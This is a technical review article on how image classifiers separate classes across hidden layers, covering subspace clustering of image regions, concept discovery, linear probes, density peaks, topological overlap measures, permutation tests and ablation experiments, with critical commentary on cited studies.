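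*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) similarly objects that CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning. Model stitching connects the first part of one network to the last part of another and measures how well the combination works. Its results can differ considerably from CKA's. A graph-based score of 0.6 is no easier to interpret than a CKA score, and may be harder because it depends on τ. The survey found that no similarity measure consistently did best, so changing the measure is unlikely to be enough.

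Graphs are also likely to need more images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared linear CKA with a version whose kernel counts only close neighbours. Linear CKA gave stable results with 10,000 images, while the local version needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were in the sample. In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, a similar local kernel found the right layer 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. SSC graphs are local in a different sense, but they also rely on a few neighbours per image, and adding images can change which neighbours those are.

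In one respect, exact self-expression is more robust than linear CKA. If xᵢ = Xcᵢ, then Axᵢ = AXcᵢ for any matrix A, so stretching some directions of a layer doesn't change which exact combinations are available. This is reasonable, because a following linear layer can undo the stretching. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by all such changes can't distinguish between layers in which all the images' vectors are linearly independent. The exact low-rank matrix is the identity matrix for every such layer. With 4,000 images, this would apply to almost every hidden layer of the small classifier from the start of this article, and all those layers would have a similarity of 1. Allowing some error or dropping weak components avoids the problem, but makes the result depend on the stretching again.

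## Clustering image regions instead of whole images

So far, each node of the graph has been a whole image. Such a graph can show that cats and birds separate at some layer, but not which parts of the images account for the grouping. The sky-like background, for example, was only a guess at why a network misclassified the cat as a bird. Using image regions as nodes makes such guesses easier to check.

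### One data point per grid cell

For a standard 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 outputs a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 512 responses in each. A whole-image graph uses all 100,352 responses as one activation vector. A region-level graph treats the 512 responses of each cell as a separate data point, called a feature vector, so one photograph contributes 196 points.

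If a wheel moves one cell to the right, the whole-image vector changes a lot, but the wheel's feature vectors stay nearly the same and move over one cell. A wheel on the left of one photograph and a wheel on the right of another can therefore be neighbours in the graph. The regions are only roughly local, though, because each cell in a deep layer responds to an area of the image much larger than the cell.

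Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) applied SSC to such vectors in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*. They define a concept as a low-dimensional linear subspace of the feature-vector space. Ideally, each concept corresponds to something visible, such as wheels, but the method does not enforce this.

1. Choose images, usually from one class, and sample their feature vectors. For a 14-by-14 grid, they used 128 images and 80% of the vectors, which makes about 20,000.
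2. Write each vector as a sparse combination of the others, using an elastic-net solver.
3. Remove outliers. A vector that fits no subspace needs large coefficients, so they set a cutoff at the 75th percentile of the coefficients' ℓ₁ norm and solve again for the remaining vectors.
4. Build W as before and divide it by spectral clustering, usually into five clusters.
5. Run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, on each cluster. The strongest components form a basis for the concept's subspace, and a heuristic decides how many to keep.

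Step 3 discards about a quarter of the vectors however clean the data are, so a rare part of an object could disappear here.

To locate a concept in a new image, they measure the angle θ between each cell's feature vector φ and the subspace. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|U^\top \phi\|}{\|\phi\|}.$$

For the floor in the earlier example and the vector (1, 1, 1), the cosine is 1.41/1.73, so the angle is about 35°. Enlarging the grid of angles to the size of the photograph gives a concept map. A cell counts as showing the concept if its angle is below the median for the cluster's members, a strict rule that excludes half of those members.

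To test whether the network uses a concept, which a concept map doesn't show, the method adds up pixel scores from Integrated Gradients over the concept's region. Integrated Gradients computes these scores by following the network's gradient from a neutral image to the actual one. PredDiff instead replaces the region with other content and measures the change in the prediction. Across 42 random ImageNet classes, the two methods' rankings of the five concepts had a median rank correlation of 0.9, which for five items means that one pair of neighbours is swapped.

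### Shirts, heads, ball and floor

In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the basketball class of ImageNet produced four usable concepts: shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. A fifth concept was not active in any test image. The concepts were named by looking at the maps.

Vielhaben and colleagues compared these subspaces with single directions from PCA on all the feature vectors. The PCA maps were less localized, and none of them picked out the ball. PCA needed separate directions for shirts and backgrounds of different colours, whereas one subspace can hold many colours. If the feature vectors for red and yellow shirts point in different directions, both lie in the plane that those directions span, along with every mixture of the two. Images of golden retrievers vary less than basketball scenes, and PCA did better on them, although it used two directions for the nose.

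The comparison with PCA changes two things at once, because PCA does not group the vectors first and limits each concept to one dimension. In an appendix, Vielhaben and colleagues kept the SSC clusters but reduced each to its strongest component, and found that these single directions also had some value. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the clustering rather than the extra dimensions.

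*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) starts from the opposite view, that patches showing one concept lie in the same direction. It defines that direction as the one perpendicular to a flat border between the concept and everything else. But such a border always has one perpendicular direction, even if the vectors on either side vary along dozens of others, so a concept can be well separated by a border and still be multi-dimensional.

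Vielhaben and colleagues also ran a quantitative test on a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. They removed concept regions from test images in order of relevance and filled the gaps from the surrounding image. Accuracy fell faster per removed pixel than with PCA or with ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments before clustering them. This shows that the regions matter to the network, but it is weaker evidence about subspaces, since any method that finds important regions would do well.

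### Why five?

The number of clusters was preset to five, although the largest eigengap for the police van class gives only two. The table lists the five concepts that each network produced for this class, with their average relevance.

| VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Livery, 8.0 | Livery and windows, 5.4 |
| Windows, 7.8 | Emergency lights, 3.1 |
| Tyres and underbody, 3.7 | Tyres and underbody, 1.2 |
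| Street, 0.5 | Street, 0.3 |
| Buildings, 0.3 | Sky and background, 0.02 |

Vielhaben and colleagues take the emergency lights as a hint that the two networks use different strategies. However, their appendix shows that VGG16 also has an emergency-light concept with more than five clusters. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the number of clusters the analyst chooses.

Concepts were also broader in the final block of the ResNet50 than one block earlier. One concept in the final block covered the van's upper body, its windows and the buildings behind it. This could reflect more abstract processing, but it could also reflect the final block's coarser grid, which has half the resolution in each direction.

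### Parts that classes share

The Grassmann distance measures how far apart two subspaces are. It combines their principal angles:

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \dots + \theta_r^2},$$

where r is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The floor and the wall share a line, so their angles are 0° and 90° and their distance is π/2, or 1.57. The distance depends on r, which makes it hard to compare across dimensions. Two ten-dimensional subspaces with every angle at 30° are 1.66 apart, farther than two perpendicular lines.

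Vielhaben and colleagues extracted four concepts from each of four vehicle classes (beach wagon, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck) and four more from all the classes combined. When they sorted the 20 concepts by distance from the trailer truck's wheel concept, the tyre concepts formed one group and the backgrounds another. The maps of the four most similar wheel concepts were almost indistinguishable, and each also highlighted wheels on the other classes' vehicles. This layer of VGG16 seems to represent wheels in much the same way across the vehicle classes.

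Their experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, suggests the opposite. A ResNet50 trained on 40 facial attributes had nose and hair concepts for both "male" and "female" images, which they describe as highly specific to each. They divided each image's smallest angle to a concept by that concept's threshold, so values below 1 mean that the concept is active. For the male chin, nose and hairline concepts, the averages were 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 on male faces and 0.99, 1.05 and 1.01 on female faces. This is weak evidence of specificity, because the differences are only 3 to 6% and are given without any measure of spread.

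### How the subspaces held up

The same researchers followed up with an exact accounting for the last hidden layer. In Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, each class score splits into one contribution per concept, plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. If w is the class's weight vector and w⊥ its part outside the concept subspaces, the completeness of a set of concepts is

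$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w_\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The table shows the average, over ten classes, of what a ResNet50 with an improved training recipe needed to reach a completeness of 0.5. The distance is the Grassmann distance, scaled so that orthogonal subspaces are always 1.57 apart.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 |
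| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 |

A distance of 1.19 corresponds to an angle of 68°, so the SSC clusters of a class span quite different directions. This is better evidence for several subspaces within a class than the number of clusters is. The paper calls the SSC explanation more concise because it needs 30 times fewer concepts than PCA. But SSC uses more dimensions in total, about 212 compared with 147 for PCA.

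Forcing the SSC subspaces to be orthogonal left only one useful concept per class. The training recipe also had a large effect. For the beach wagon class, five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 in a ResNet50 with the original weights, but only 0.49 in one trained with the improved recipe.

People found the concepts hard to tell apart. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) showed 41 participants a highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same class. Participants picked the right concept 31% of the time for the 2023 method and 43% for ACE, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept SSC but replaced grid cells with segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects. They made other changes too, but the result suggests that the coarse grid was a bigger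 problem than the subspaces. The study also makes labels like "heads" and "shirts" in the earlier work less certain.

Because the Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people approved, some of the improvement reflects human ideas about objects rather than the classifier's. The model also determines the number of clusters, which is the average number of segments per image. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists from 11 clusters for airliners to 20 for police vans, whereas the 2022 study used five. *ConceptScope* (2025) argues that this version finds coarse parts, such as an airplane's tail, but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes.

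Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) posed a harder challenge in *Beyond Scalars* by dropping the assumption that concepts are flat. They studied four vision transformers, networks that keep one vector for each patch of the image and one "class token" for the whole image. They used UMAP and then a search for dense regions to group these vectors into clusters of any shape. One would expect a layer's concepts to be most similar to those of a direct neighbour, so they counted how often this was true as a check.

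| Concepts | Patches | Class token |
|---|---|---|
| SSC subspaces | 70–90% | 16–33% |
| K-means clusters | 81–100% | 50–91% |
| Clusters of any shape | 90–100% | 75–100% |

K-means did at least as well as SSC in all eight comparisons. The check somewhat favours the new method, because SSC and k-means had to use the number of clusters that the new method found. The check also measures consistency between layers, not whether the vectors lie on subspaces. The result is still poor for SSC, especially on the class token, which is the closest equivalent to a whole-image activation vector.

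Researchers still use SSC on image regions. *VideoAnchor* (2025) uses it to cluster the visual tokens of a multimodal model. Puścian's *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (2026) applies the 2023 method to image patches, but lists as an open question whether concepts must be linear subspaces.

### Unions and sums

SSC assigns each feature vector to one subspace. But the vector for a wheel in shadow might be the sum of a wheel part and a shadow part, and so lie in neither the wheel subspace nor the shadow subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such sums. The method learns a dictionary of small subspaces, called blocks, and writes each vector as a sum of points from a few blocks.

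On DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. These results support the 2022 claim that concepts have several dimensions, but not the idea that each region belongs to only one concept. One block tracked light brightness across twelve different 3D models. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a single block represented curve orientations as a closed loop, so the points in a subspace need not fill it.

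Three dimensions per block and 44 per SSC subspace may be compatible, because an SSC subspace has to capture everything that varies among its cells, including colour, lighting and pose, while a block captures one component.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise finds that one or two components typically capture at least 95% of the variance of an attribute such as size, and that different attributes are nearly orthogonal. The parts of a dog probably have more in common than size and position do, which could explain why orthogonality worsened the results in the 2023 experiments. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that concepts lie in low-dimensional subspaces as implicit in earlier work and "not otherwise verified".

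### What happens to one subspace per class

The assumption that each class has one subspace fails for image regions. The regions of a basketball scene lie in several subspaces, and vehicle classes share some of theirs. Whole images could still fit the assumption if the network averages activations over the grid, as ResNet does before its output layer. An image's averaged vector is then a sum of contributions from its parts, so all the images of a class lie in the sum of the part subspaces, which is itself one larger subspace.

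These larger subspaces would be hard to separate. Ten subspaces of up to 212 dimensions each could need 2,120 dimensions, more than the 2,048 in ResNet50's last hidden layer. If a pickup and a tow truck have the same wheel subspace, their class subspaces share those directions and aren't disjoint, contrary to what Saini and colleagues inferred from their 2021 graphs. SSC could still link most images correctly if few of them lie close to the shared directions.

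Without averaging, the position of each part also matters. Each arrangement of parts on the grid gives a different subspace of the whole-image space, and five parts on 196 cells have about 10¹³⁷ possible arrangements. Real photographs use only a tiny fraction of these, but 1,000 images per class would still cover that fraction thinly. A whole-image graph could therefore look mixed at a layer that already represents wheels and wings well, because the objects appear in different places. A second graph built from activations averaged over the grid would show how much of the apparent mixing comes from position.

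## Checking the separation with other measurements

Several researchers have measured class separation in image classifiers without SSC graphs. Most of their measures also show more separation in deeper layers, so the trend doesn't depend on self-expression. The measures differ in how gradual the change looks. Linear probe accuracy rises steadily through the whole network, while distinct clusters of images can appear within the last few layers.

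### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activation vectors of one hidden layer. For an activation vector h, it computes softmax(Vh + b) with its own weights V and constants b, so its borders between classes are flat. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how well flat borders separate the classes in that layer.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes on 16 successive blocks of a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They averaged each channel over the grid, because a probe with hundreds of thousands of inputs can fit even random labels. The probes' error on held-out images was 88%, 76%, 51% and 31% at the ends of the network's four stages. The error rose only once from one block to the next, by one point. Later stages have more channels,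 which gives a probe more inputs, but this can't explain the whole trend. All six blocks of the third stage have 1,024 channels, and the error fell from 77% to 51% between the first and the last.

Deeper layers make information about the class easier for a linear classifier to use, but they can't contain more of it than the layers they are computed from.

A probe can succeed even if the activation vectors form no clusters. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose outputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, each averaging 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for trucks. Their sum then averages 300 for cats and −300 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 100, so a flat border at zero classifies 99.9% of the images correctly. But the squared distance between two images averages 20,000 within a class and 20,036 between classes. With 1,000 images per class, only about 60% of an image's nearest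 neighbours would belong to its own class, compared with 50% by chance.

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-to-one linear map preserves linear separability. Such a map can still create clusters. If the next layer stretches the direction of that sum a hundredfold, squared distances between the classes become ten times as large as those within them, while the flat border still classifies the same images correctly. Clusters can therefore appear at a layer where probe accuracy doesn't change.

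SSC can also succeed where a probe fails. If one class lies along the line y = x and another along y = −x, both spread evenly around the origin, SSC separates them perfectly, but no straight line can. High probe accuracy is therefore good evidence that classes are separable, but little evidence of whether they form subspaces.

### Density peaks in a ResNet152

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for clusters directly by finding regions where activation vectors are dense, without using class labels. The data were 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and the main network was a ResNet152.

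1. For each image i, measure the distance rᵢ to its 30th nearest neighbour and estimate the density as

$$\rho_i = \frac{30}{N\,\omega_d\, r_i^d}.$$

Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Typically d is between 10 and 100, even in layers with 100,000 neurons.

2. Mark an image as a peak if it is denser than all its neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of a denser image.
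3. Assign every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. Merge two peaks if the density between them is not significantly lower than at the peaks themselves.

The results first appeared in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020).

| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large ones, roughly for light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly objects |
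| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | Smaller ones for groups such as dogs, insects and cars |
| 148 | Many, for single classes or groups of similar classes |
| 152 | About one per class |

The network thus stops grouping images by brightness, separates animals from objects, and separates the classes only after layer 142. An image's nearest neighbours changed just as abruptly. At layer 142, about 10% of the nearest 30 belonged to its class, and about ten layers later 72% did.

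This looks very different from a modularity curve that rises smoothly with depth, partly because of the significance threshold in step 4. Two peaks can move apart gradually over many layers, but the method counts them as one until the gap between them passes the threshold. In a VGG19, a pooling layer brought the animal and object peaks closer together without mixing their images, and the method merged them. Modularity has no such threshold, so a small shift of edge weight towards an image's own class raises it immediately.

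The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the share of same-class neighbours also jumped, and that measure doesn't use a threshold. Doimo also used CKA to compare each layer with the output. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers, while a version that counts only close neighbours rose late. The rise was sharper when the neighbours had to be closer. Coarse differences, such as animals versus objects, develop early and affect linear CKA, but an image's nearest neighbours change only when the fine classes separate. Linear probes on the same ResNet152 improved almost linearly with depth. Their accuracy at telling animals from objects had levelled off by about layer 124, before the individual classes had formed any peaks.

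The layer where the share of same-class neighbours begins to rise also depends on the images. In a ResNet152 trained on CIFAR-10, it was around layer 34 instead of layer 142. Most of the SSC experiments used CIFAR-10, so one would expect a more gradual rise in them. The 2021 modularity curves could also miss a jump within a block because they have only one point per block. Building SSC graphs for every layer from 142 to 152 on the same ImageNet photographs would show whether modularity jumps there as well.

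A Vision Transformer changed more gradually than the ResNet152. Peaks containing mostly one class appeared around the middle of its 24 blocks. About 40% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class by block 12, rising to 75% by the end. Accurate classifiers therefore do not all change abruptly, although this analysis used only the transformer's class token.

We can't tell much from the number of peaks without the labels. An untrained ResNet152 had 50 to 150 peaks at every layer examined, and more than the trained network in the first two blocks. Doimo attributes this to the lower intrinsic dimension of the untrained layers, which makes gaps in density easier to detect. The intrinsic dimension is highest at layer 34, which may partly explain why that layer has a single peak.

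### The overlap of class clouds

Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured how much two classes overlap. Draw a ball of radius r around the activation vector of every cat and every dog, and consider the region that lies in both a cat ball and a dog ball. Its Euler characteristic, χ(r), is in two dimensions the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, so two patches give 2 and a ring gives 0. The measure adds up the absolute value of χ(r) over a range of radii and divides it by what random labels would give:

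$$\text{overlap quotient} = \frac{\int |\chi(r)|\,dr}{\text{average of the same integral over shuffled labels}}.$$

A quotient of 1 means the two classes overlap as much as two random groups of images, and 0 means no measurable overlap. Ring-shaped overlaps could make the quotient misleadingly low, but a check found none in 52,650 measurements.

The table shows averages over all 45 pairs of ten classes.

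| Network | Overlap quotient, from early to late |
|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.72, 0.63, 0.57, 0.18 |
| ResNet-56, ten classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.79 at the start, 0.06 at the end |
| Small Vision Transformer trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 0.31 at block 6, 0.39 in the last hidden layer |
| Larger pretrained Vision Transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 0.68, 0.53, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 |

In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, nearly three quarters of the drop happened in the last of three stages. That stage has 18 convolutional layers, so the drop could have been gradual or sudden within it. A simpler measure on the same data ranked the layers in the same order. For each pair of classes, the share of an image's five nearest neighbours that came from the other class fell from 0.36 to 0.03, where chance would give about 0.5.

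The exception is the transformer trained from scratch, whose overlap rose again near the output. The nearest-neighbour measure showed no such reversal, as the share of neighbours from the other class kept falling over the same blocks, from 0.13 to 0.09. Majhi attributes the reversal to too little training data rather than to the architecture, because the pretrained transformer showed no reversal even before fine-tuning. That is plausible, but the pretrained model was also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

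Calculating the overlap in many dimensions takes so much computation that Majhi first projected each layer onto its five strongest directions. If an early layer separates cats from dogs only in its twentieth-strongest direction, the quotient does not reflect that separation. Majhi found the same pattern across layers with three, four or six directions, but six is still very few. The quotients may therefore make the classes in early layers look more mixed than they are.

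*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compares several distance measures in the last hidden layers of a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2. By every measure, images of the same class were closer together than images of different classes, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. The study covers only three classes and one layer per network, so it supports separation near the output but can't show how that separation develops across layers.

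### Permutation tests and a misleading scale

Two groups of images never have exactly the same positions, so some apparent separation can arise by chance. A permutation test measures how much. Pool 200 cats and 200 dogs, shuffle their labels, and compute the overlap again. After B shuffles,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with overlap no larger than observed}}{1 + B}.$$

If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the real labelling would be equivalent to another random shuffle, so a very low p-value would be rare. Majhi used 199 shuffles, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, cats and dogs were indistinguishable from random groups through the first stage and significantly separated from the second stage onward.

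That test applies to one layer at a time. To compare two layers, or two moments in training, Majhi divided the images into eight sets and calculated the change in overlap for each. If there were no real change, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Recalculating the average difference for all 256 possible combinations of signs shows how unusual the observed average is. If all eight differences have the same sign, p is 2/256, or 0.008.

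A first version of this comparison gave badly wrong results because it did not normalize the integral, which grows with the size of the activations. In the first epoch of training a ResNet-20, the activations in the deepest stage spread out so much that the average for shuffled labels grew twentyfold. Of 12,375 tests on changes between checkpoints, 5,633 were significant, and every significant change in the first epoch was an increase in overlap. Dividing the integral by the range of radii, which also grows with the activations, removed the problem. After this correction, 2,707 changes were significant, of which 2,026 were decreases in overlap.

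The uncorrected version also showed many changes in the network's first layer between epochs 50 and 60, when weight decay was shrinking the activations there. In the corrected results, the late changes were in the deepest stage and followed reductions in the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, there was no late wave of changes. This fits the jumps in SSC-CKA that Saini and colleagues observed in deep blocks when the learning rate dropped. However, the late wave disappeared under a stricter correction for the number of tests.

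An SSC graph with a fixed τ has a similar weakness, because longer activation vectors act like a larger τ. Majhi's results show that such an effect can produce thousands of statistically significant changes, many of them in the wrong direction.

### Controls for an SSC graph

Shuffling the labels is the control that needs the least computation, because SSC doesn't use them and W stays the same. The analyst shuffles the class labels 999 times and recalculates modularity each time. With 10,000 images, the shuffled scores would all be very close to zero, so almost any layer would pass. In Majhi's experiments, 34 to 40 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes were significantly separated even in the last hidden layer of untrained networks. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that training had any effect, though the test can reveal pairs of classes that a layer fails to separate.

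Raw pixels and untrained networks provide more demanding baselines. The table gives Majhi's average overlap quotients for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Labels | First layer | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Correct | 0.74 | – |
| ResNet-20 before training | Correct | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-20 after training | Correct | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-20 trained on random labels | The same random labels | 1.02 | 0.26 |

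Training hardly changed the first layer, which separates the classes about as well as the pixels do. This result and the measurements by Lu and colleagues suggest that modularity levels off early in shallow layers because training can improve them only a little. Baseline separation can be very high on easy data. In Alain and Bengio's untrained network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers.

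The last row of the table comes from a network that memorized a random label for every training image. Its last stage separated the random classes almost as well as the normally trained network separated the real ones, although the images in each random class had nothing in common. Separating training images near the output therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful. The 2021 experiment avoids this problem by using 10,000 test images, whose labels the network can't have memorized because it wasn't trained on them.

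If a network has memorized shuffled labels, it would be worth scoring its SSC graph against both the shuffled and the true labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained on heavily shuffled labels. Fitting one subspace to each true class in a hidden layer, then assigning each new image to the subspace at the smallest angle to its activations, recovered the true classes with high accuracy. An SSC graph could likewise follow the true classes even when the network's predictions are nearly useless.

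Majhi's memorizing network showed no separation by the random labels before its last stage, and the 2025 SSC study also found that memorizing networks differ mainly in their last layers. This pattern may not hold generally. According to *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about where in a network memorization takes place.

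Repeated samples would show whether a small difference between two layers is real. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could be split into eight sets of 1,250, with one SSC graph per set and layer. The sign test described above then applies to modularity. Eight small graphs take 1/64 as much computation as one large graph, but 125 images per class may be too few. Different samples of images don't capture differences between training runs, so the analysis also needs several networks with different starting weights.

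Finally, the analyst should repeat everything with the activation vectors scaled to length 1. If modularity still rises with depth, differences in scale between layers did not cause the trend.

Saini and colleagues reported none of these controls in 2021. They tracked modularity across epochs, but such a curve can replace an untrained network as a control only if it starts before the first epoch. In Majhi's experiment, a quarter of all significant changes happened during that epoch.

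The 2025 study by Saini and colleagues went further by training networks on partly random labels, using several networks per experiment, comparing the results with linear probes, and choosing a cutoff that doesn't depend on a layer's overall scale. However, the study used low-rank coefficients, so these checks don't directly apply to sparse graphs. The best outside support for the modularity of sparse graphs is still the work of Lu and colleagues, who used cosine graphs and included untrained networks and repeated samples.

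### Damaging the network

All of this evidence is observational, whereas ablation experiments switch off part of a network and measure what changes. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, ablated small networks with three convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. They switched off a random half of the units in one layer by setting their incoming weights and biases to zero, and averaged the change in accuracy over 100 random selections of units.

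One network classified handwritten Japanese characters with 95.3% accuracy. Damage to its first convolutional layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one class but only 0.4 for another. Meyes and colleagues measured class separation by plotting each layer's activations with UMAP and counting how many of an image's six nearest neighbours in the plot shared its class. In the output layer, the damage made classes overlap, and the misclassified images no longer formed separate clusters. In the hidden layers, the neighbour count barely changed.

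The damage clearly caused both the errors and the overlap at the output, but it doesn't follow that the overlap caused the errors. In the output layer, overlap and errors are nearly the same thing, because the network picks the class with the largest output.

The hidden layers are more informative. Suppose the damage shifts all the images of one class by the same amount. They stay together and apart from the other classes, so their neighbours don't change. But the later layers still have weights suited to the old positions, and the shifted images may now fall on the wrong side of a border. An SSC graph could then keep a high modularity while accuracy collapses. (The score may also have missed a real change, since it averages over all ten classes and relies on UMAP pictures.)

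Training a new linear probe on the damaged layer would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe separates the affected class well, the layer still has the necessary information and the later layers do not use it. If the probe also fails, the damage has probably destroyed the separation.

Separation also didn't predict which classes were most vulnerable to damage. In the network for ordinary handwritten digits, 3 and 7 were equally well separated in the input images, but damage lowered accuracy most for 7 and least for 3. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network represents 3 more redundantly. They also caution, in the conclusion of *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, that switching off a single unit can't show whether that unit is important by itself or belongs to a larger path through the network.

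Another kind of intervention is to change how the networks are trained. Across 96 ResNets, Majhi found that augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, raised accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the overlap quotient in the last stage for 44 of 45 pairs of classes. Weight decay raised accuracy by 3.3 points but slightly increased the quotient for 32 pairs. Accuracy can therefore improve without more separation by this measure.

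Majhi also tried to increase separation directly by adding a training penalty for activation vectors of different classes that lie close together. The penalty fell, but the overlap quotient in the last hidden layer rose from 0.16 to 0.34. The network had reduced the penalty by making its activations larger, without separating the classes.

A more direct experiment would leave the weights alone and change the activations. For example, one could move the activation vectors of cat images at one hidden layer part of the way towards the average vector for bird images, then run the remaining layers. Moving them equally far in random directions would be the control. If the shift towards birds caused many more errors than the random shifts, that would be evidence that later layers rely on the separation between the two classes.
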